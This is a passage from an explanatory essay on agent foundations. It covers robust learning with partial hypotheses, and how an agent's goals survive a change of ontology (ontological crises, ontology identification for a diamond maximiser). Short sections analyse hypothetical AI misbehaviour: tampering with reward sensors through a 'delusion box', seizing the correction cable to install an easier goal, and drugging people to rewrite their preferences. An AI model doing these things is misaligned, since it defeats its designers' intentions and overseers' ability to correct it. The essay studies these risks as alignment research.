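The benchmark *V*\* is the reward per round that someone who knew only the true hypothesis could guarantee. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the learner's average reward eventually reaches at least that level.

A more ambitious benchmark would be the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, for some problems, regret against this benchmark grows exponentially with the number of steps per episode. In the example of the 30 turns, a policy that follows the right sequence collects the reward in every episode, so a learner's regret grows with each episode it spends searching. But if the true hypothesis doesn't specify which sequence earns the reward, it guarantees no reward to any policy.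 *V*\* is then zero, and the learner has no regret relative to it.

Several hypotheses in the class can be true at once, and this lower standard requires the learner to do about as well in the long run as the best guarantee among them. If each draw from the unknown urn has a 58 per cent chance of being red, the hypotheses "40 to 60 per cent" and "55 to 65 per cent" are both true. At the same price of 45 dollars, a learner who knows only the wider range can guarantee an average of 5 dollars a round by tossing a coin, and one who knows the narrower range can guarantee 10 by betting on red. A learner with low regret for every hypothesis in the class must therefore average at least about 10 dollars a round in the long run. Similarly, a designer could include Newtonian mechanics with several margins of error, without knowing which of these versions are true.

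### What the learner can leave unexplained

One of Kosoy's examples is a small city with two sets of traffic lights. People in a residential district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of leisure trips is constant on average, and so is the traffic on the crossing road. The hypothesis does not describe how people divide their trips between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves.

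In Kosoy's model, a driver's average wait is half the length of the red light multiplied by the fraction of time it is red. Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 400 trips on the crossing road, and each set of lights has a cycle of 60 seconds. One setting gives every direction 30 seconds of green. The other gives beach traffic 40 seconds and cinema traffic 20. The total waiting time in seconds is then:

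| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lights | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Lights that favour the beach | 8,667 | 14,667 |

A learner that knew the totals would choose the equal lights. It would not need a theory of why people prefer the beach on some days, and its guarantee would hold even if drivers reacted to the lights in ways nobody could predict.

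Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm for partial hypotheses that consist of linear equations about average outcomes. The algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Physical laws with a margin of error fit this form poorly, because a margin is an inequality. Kosoy notes that inequalities on the expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds.

Learning can become much harder when a hypothesis gives only a lower limit on the expected reward. Suppose each action is a direction in a space with 100 dimensions, and the hypothesis concerns the cosine of the angle between that direction and an unknown best one. If the expected reward equals this cosine, about 100 well-chosen actions reveal the best direction, apart from noise. If the cosine is only a lower limit, the adversary can set the expected reward to exactly one half for every direction more than 60 degrees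 from the best one. Fewer than one direction in ten million lies within 60 degrees, and the identical rewards elsewhere give the learner no clue where to look.

### A market of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from bandits to a much larger family of decision problems, including tasks with several steps. Their learner uses an artificial betting market, an idea related to logical induction. The market lets it predict outcomes well enough to choose good actions, even though its hypotheses don't give definite probabilities.

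Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets odds on the next outcome. A bettor bets against the market when the odds fall outside the range its hypothesis allows, and a bettor with a true hypothesis profits reliably from such bets. But the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than that total, so the odds can't stay far outside a true hypothesis's range for long. With a million hypotheses, the total error, measured by a standard squared distance between distributions, stays below about 19 with a probability of 99 per cent. A Bayesian learner with a true, complete hypothesis has a similar limit.

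The market's predictions can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic, which could mislead the learner about how well it is doing. For example, a true hypothesis might be that an action earns at least 0.7, while the action really earns 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

For tasks with a finite number of states, the new regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with that number to the power 2/3. The proof uses hypotheses that set only a lower limit on an expected quantity, so the inequalities are manageable when there are few states and actions. For infinite classes of hypotheses, the market is designed to widen each hypothesis by a small margin so that a finite number of them covers the whole class.

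Appel and Kosoy don't provide a fast way to run the learner. Kosoy and Pathak worked on this problem in October 2026, for a linear version of robust bandits. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. Both balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of the action and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the action with the average outcome. A further condition prevents the solutions of these equations from only just touching the ball of outcomes.

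The basic algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and chooses the action with the best worst case in that region. It repeats the action for a while and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. If the average falls inside, the learner has earned about as much as it expected, so its regret is small. Enlargements are rare because their number grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The learner is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but plans for the worst case in everything that hypothesis leaves open.

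This version's regret grows as *T* to the power 2/3. An improved version stops repeating an action as soon as the results clearly differ from its predictions, and its regret grows as the square root of *T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can do much better, because this setting includes an older bandit problem in which square-root regret is the best possible. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of rounds and the size of the problem.

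Small changes to the set-up make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody has found one:

| Change to the linear case | What Kosoy and Pathak found |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| The actions form a simplex | Still fast, with square-root regret |
| The actions form a general shape with flat faces | NP-hard |
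| The equations contain products of action, outcome and hypothesis | NP-hard |

A simplex generalises a triangle to any number of dimensions. The possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so the change in the first row is natural. In all these hard cases, finding the best action is difficult even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

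These results are very new, so other mathematicians have had little time to check them. According to the paper, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to square-root regret, and AI models drafted the detailed proofs, which the two researchers revised over several rounds.

### Building worlds from laws

An earlier theory uses partial descriptions for a different purpose, to build complete environments. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) describes each observation as a list of features. A law predicts some of these features from the history and the next action, and makes no prediction about the others. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws never contradict one another and together predict every feature.

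A few laws can generate many environments. If an observation has 20 features, each always 0 or always 1, it takes only 40 laws to specify every possible value of every feature. Together, these laws generate 2²⁰ environments, or about a million.

The agent picks the most favourable environment that fits its history and acts on it. Either the rewards arrive as predicted or some law fails, and a failed law removes every environment that relies on it. The number of serious mistakes therefore depends on the number of laws instead of the number of environments. Suppose a mistake is any step at which the agent's prospects are more than one per cent of the maximum below the best available, with a discount factor of 0.99. The bound for the 20 features is then about 9,200 mistakes. If the agent could remove only one environment at a time, it would be about 480 million. (In this simple example a single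 observation would reveal all 20 values, so both bounds are far too cautious.)

The laws make learning faster, but they do not weaken the realizability assumption. Some combination of them must still describe the true environment completely, and every law must be deterministic. If even one feature has no law that predicts it correctly, the class does not contain the true environment. A robust learner could leave that feature unspecified.

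Sunehag and Hutter also had to accept that no agent can guarantee a good result in choices like the one between the two locking doors. They suggest that a cautious agent could first rule out every action that would be disastrous in at least one environment in its class, and then be optimistic about the rest. This agent would rule out both doors and have to reconsider.

### Is nature really an adversary?

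Planning for the worst case seems odd if nothing in nature is trying to harm the agent. One defence is that an agent can't improve what it knows nothing about, so those things will probably turn out about average, which is much worse than what it could achieve with more knowledge. This is a good reason to expect average outcomes, but it doesn't justify expecting the worst ones.

A better defence of the worst-case rule is that the alternatives need information the agent doesn't have. To expect average luck, the agent would need weights for averaging over the credal set. Kosoy objects that any such average turns the agent back into a Bayesian one, whose guarantees cover only environments that match its prior. The adversary in her thesis is mainly a metaphor for whatever is too difficult to model. Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed in 1989 that the rule follows from plausible axioms about preferences,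 though someone who dislikes the rule can reject an axiom. People avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn, but that shows only that they often behave as the rule prescribes.

AIXI already plans for the worst case to some extent. Its universal mixture leaves some probability unassigned, which can be read as a chance that the world ends or just as some programs making no further prediction. Suppose the mixture gives a 50 per cent chance to a reward of 1, a 40 per cent chance to a reward of 0, and leaves 10 per cent unassigned. Rescaling the assigned probabilities to add up to 1 gives an expected reward of about 0.56. Counting the unassigned part as zero reward gives 0.5, which is also the lowest expected reward possible however the missing 10 per cent is assigned, if rewards are never negative. Under that condition, an agent that expects no reward after a program stops makes the same choices as one that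 plans for the worst.

How much reward a pessimistic learner loses depends on its class of hypotheses. When the world is more favourable than its hypotheses guarantee, the learner can gain the extra reward only if the class also includes a narrower true hypothesis. Without one, a learner betting on draws from an urn would keep choosing its bets by coin toss even if the urn always favoured red.

### Does the world obey any constraint we can state?

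Partial hypotheses make realizability easier to satisfy, but at least one hypothesis in the class must still be true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is certainly true, but its worst case is the lowest possible reward, so it gives no useful guarantee. Every useful hypothesis rules something out, and what it rules out could happen. For example, Newtonian mechanics with a margin of error would be false in a simulation whose operators sometimes moved a planet.

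A designer can allow for rare failures of a law by assuming only that it holds with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent in each round, and that anything may happen otherwise. This assumption also defines a credal set. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, allowing for these failures lowers the guaranteed reward by at most 0.001 per round. The assumption covers an operator who occasionally intervenes, as long as the chance of intervention is at most 0.1 per cent in every round. It doesn't cover a law that fails whenever the agent enters some untested range of conditions, so the designer would have to assume nothing about what happens in that range.

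The learning results also assume that the learner can always try again. A robust bandit offers the same actions in every round, and Appel and Kosoy's longer tasks restart after each episode. The adversary can be as hostile as the hypothesis allows, but it can't permanently take away the learner's options. The theorems therefore give no guarantee for an agent that can't restart in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

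An agent meant for the real universe would need a class of hypotheses broad enough that we could be sure it included a true and useful one. The natural candidate is the class of all partial hypotheses that a program can state, but no regret bound for robust learning covers a class like that. Even in a small world with 100 states, 10 actions and 10-step episodes, with rewards scaled so that the guaranteed total per episode is at most 1, Appel and Kosoy's bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about a hundred billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak list as an open problem whether their methods can make learners for such worlds fast enough to run.

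## What happens to an agent's goals when its physics is replaced?

An agent can have the true physics among its hypotheses and still be unable to do what its designers wanted. Learning changes the agent's beliefs, but the designers write its goal in advance, using the concepts they have at the time. If a 19th-century physicist had built a machine to keep the aether in a laboratory still, learning relativity would have improved the machine's predictions, but its goal would have referred to a substance that the new physics doesn't include.

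De Blanc (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the agent's model of the world, including the kinds of thing the world contains. A crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology, because its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent then has no obvious way to calculate how good an outcome is, even if it can predict the outcome perfectly.

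### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc proposed a method for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent sends one of a fixed set of signals, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the signal and the old state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. A model therefore consists of a table *T*ˣ of transition probabilities for each signal *x* and a table *A* of sensor probabilities.

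The programmer writes a utility function, which assigns each state of the old model a number that measures how good it is. To use this function in the new model, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to either of two old states with equal probability, its utility is the average of theirs.

The best map should be as close as possible to an exact one-to-one match between the models. De Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Start from a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models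 should also agree about what the agent will see. The method measures each mismatch by relative entropy, *D*, and chooses the two maps with the smallest total:

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)$$

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

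De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found and the values it gives the new squares. The last column is for a different goal, to stand in the left half of the old corridor.

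| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But this goal hardly needed translating, because the agent can see the right end in both models. The second goal is harder to translate, because the old model leaves open whether the middle square belongs to the left half. The map gives that square about half the value.

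Even the best map fits poorly in places. For example, a step to the right from the middle square always leads to the fourth square, but predicting this through the old model gives that result a probability of only 36 per cent and makes the right end more likely.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. The total counts every state equally, including states the agent will never visit, and different weights could favour a different map. The program improved random maps in small steps. Its runs ended at several different maps, and de Blanc kept the best of ten. The method also needs both models to have the same sensors and actions, and would take far too long on large models.

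Another weakness is that the method produces a translation even if the old goal has no counterpart, because some map always has the lowest total or comes arbitrarily close to it. It would give an agent built to collect phlogiston something else to collect. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. This works only if the family includes the successor theory, so it requires much the same foresight as realizability.

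### An agent that wants diamonds

LessWrong's tutorial *Ontology identification* uses the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which seems hard to misunderstand. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

AIXI cannot have this goal, because its hypotheses are programs that predict percepts. A program might predict very well without containing anything a designer could recognise as a carbon atom. The tutorial therefore restricts the hypotheses to simulated universes of up to 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, written by designers who know only the physics of about 1910. In these simulations every carbon atom carries the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so the utility function only has to count the atoms labelled 6 that are bonded to exactly four others with the same label.

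The real universe has atomic nuclei and quantum fields, which none of these simulations contain. The agent can still predict its percepts, because in a big enough universe of classical atoms, some atoms could form a computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. After enough quantum experiments, this is probably the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The class therefore contains the correct percept probabilities, but the agent tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer. The tutorial does not predict what the agent would actually do.

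Adding quantum universes to the class would not help if the utility function detected no sixes in them and returned zero. Every action would then have the same utility in those universes, so the agent would behave exactly as if it had given them a prior of zero. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in a quantum universe, and gives the remaining one in a million to the computer in a classical universe. It would give up a planet's worth of diamond in the quantum universe for one extra diamond atom in the classical one.

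The obvious repair, redefining carbon atoms as atoms whose nuclei have six protons, leaves open how many neutrons they may have. Designers who knew nothing about nuclei could not have specified this. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. LessWrong compares asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who had met only humans and rocks might never have had to decide which features of a person matter morally. A new theory that divides familiar things into parts raises many such questions, and the old goal may not settle them.

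*Embedded Agency* lists ontological crises among the difficulties of modelling a world that contains the agent. In the discussion of it, a reader found this strange, because an agent outside its environment could face the same crisis. The diamond example supports this objection. *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and is separate from the world it acts on, yet the problem remains. The crisis arises because the agent's goal is about the world, whether or not the agent is part of it.

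An agent with limited computing power may also change how it represents carbon without any new physics, because it has found a more efficient way to store the information. According to LessWrong, this will probably cause trouble long before any agent discovers new physical laws.

### Goals about percepts

An agent's possible percepts stay the same when it changes its physics, so a goal stated in terms of percepts never needs translating. AIXI's goal of a high total reward is one example. But designers usually want something to happen in the world, and the reward only indicates whether it has.

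Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability *p*, and that if it does, honest work would earn an average reward of *r*, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is then worth at least *p*, while honest work is worth at most

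$$p\,r + (1 - p)$$

If *r* is 0.8, the agent prefers the box once *p* exceeds five sixths. By exploring, it can become almost certain that the box exists. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, but the conclusion is plausible for any agent that values only its observations. For example, an agent whose goal was to see pictures of diamonds could hold a picture in front of its camera.

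*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the true reward from the one the agent observes. A chess judge might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an agent that has altered its reward sensor to always report 1 will observe a reward of 1 even when it loses.

*Embedded Agency* credits Daniel Dewey with an alternative in which the agent judges predicted outcomes with its current utility function, instead of predicting its reward sensor's readings. A plan to tamper with the sensor then scores badly, because the outcome has no value under that function. But the function has to apply to whatever model the agent uses to predict outcomes, so the problem of translating it to a new model remains.

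### Goals about everyday things

*Embedded Agency* points out that almost everything people value exists only in high-level models. Someone who likes a table doesn't have to care whether it is made of particles or strings. Designers could make an agent value the hard, sparkling material itself, whatever it turns out to be made of. The agent would then have to identify that material in each new theory of physics. A model with several levels of description might help, but according to LessWrong, nobody has worked out how probabilities should behave in one.

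Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions of what it should value, such as texts, images or measurements. The agent learns a model of its environment and searches the model for something that matches. It then values the state of that thing in the model, not its sensor readings. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs, which he believes are resting happily in the kitchen although he cannot see or hear them. He acknowledges that the search may find no match, and that the descriptions are assumptions about the environment, so the method cannot work in every possible world. He gives two examples but no general proof.

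Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts are certain to survive a change of theory. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that explain the connection between those parts by hidden variables. Once the hidden variables are known, one part provides no further information about the other. An old variable can always be calculated from the new model's hidden variables if it meets two conditions:

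1. It fully explains the connection between the two parts.
2. Either part is enough on its own to work it out.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and two distant portions share almost no other information. A new theory's hidden variables have to explain everything the two portions share, so those variables must contain the temperature. The second condition, that each part reveals the variable, is necessary because a rival theory could use one of the parts as its hidden variable. If that part did not reveal the old variable, nobody could recover it from the rival theory.

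The theorem also covers approximate cases. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1000, the same side nearly always comes up more often in both. Knowing the majority side in the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side.

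This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was a temperature, but it applies only if the two theories agree about the parts. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the parts are the detailed states of portions of gas, which quantum theory describes in a new way. To translate temperature into quantum theory, the agent would need parts that both theories describe alike, such as the readings of two thermometers. Many pairs of things also have no variable that meets both conditions. Even where the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, the agent still has to find it.

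*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post, proposes that agents should value events directly, without first completely describing a physical world. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. A reviewer agreed that the problem was real but thought the proposal only hinted at a solution, since it did not specify a language for describing events or how their values should change with new observations. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions.

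### Leaving the goal open

An agent that is unsure what its goal means in a new theory could weigh several translations by probability. Suppose it assigns 70 per cent probability to counting every nucleus with six protons as carbon, and 30 per cent to counting only those that also have six neutrons. A carbon-14 diamond is then worth 0.7 times as much as an ordinary one, so the agent has a reason to make ordinary diamonds first and to ask its programmers whether carbon-14 diamonds count.

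An agent can ask its programmers to clarify its goal only if it can identify them. According to LessWrong, if the agent's definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the discovery that makes its goal unclear also makes it unclear whom to ask. Designers could instead define a correction as any message that arrives on a certain cable, which would remain well defined in any physics. But an agent that takes its goal from those messages may have a reason to seize the cable and send itself an easier goal.

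This danger remains even if the agent finds the right people. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical agent that correctly identifies human preferences as what it should satisfy, then gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

### Why did people keep their aims?

When physicists replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics, almost everybody still wanted the same things. A reader of *Ontological crisis in humans*, another LessWrong post, remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made them difficult to eat. If people cope this easily, the problem may be exaggerated.

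The post describes a robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of the world with modern particle physics. Its utility function takes objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead. The post argues that people avoid this problem because they never replace their everyday model. They continue to think in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physical formulas where these improve a prediction, so they have never had to work out which movements of particles amount to pain.

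On this account, which seems right, people's experience suggests that an agent can keep its goals in an old model and use a new one to improve its predictions, but it is not evidence that anyone can translate human values into fundamental physics. Keeping goals in the old model works well while that model still picks out the same things, as it did for apples. According to the post, it probably would not work in a future where people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds, because it would no longer be clear what counted as one person.

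Another reader argued that preferences about everyday objects already refer to the real world. Some process turns the world into a person's everyday picture of it, and the person then judges that picture. Combining these steps gives a value for any state of the world, however physics describes it. This would provide de Blanc's map without a search, but the process includes the person's mistakes, so a piece of glass that the person mistook for a diamond would count as one.

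LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear human example. *Ontological crisis in humans* doubts that this is a severe case, because the believer's world still contains the same people and objects. But one of its readers pointed out that some believers may have put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. After losing their faith, they would have to rely on preferences that had barely affected their choices before.

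Even when it is obvious how to translate a goal into the new physics, the agent still has to choose to adopt the translation. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if something we value turns out to be made of something else, we by default value what it is made of in the same way. Someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that it is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital presents this as a choice, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent. The choice is harder when one old concept turns out to cover two different things, as "heat" does for a fire and a chilli pepper.

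People who decide that nothing matters because everything is particles can change their minds, because their emotions still depend on their everyday view of the world. One reader of *Ontological crisis in humans* reported being depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning, then finding that they still cared about things. The change-collecting robot had nothing similar to rely on, because the prankster had removed the only model in which its goal made sense.
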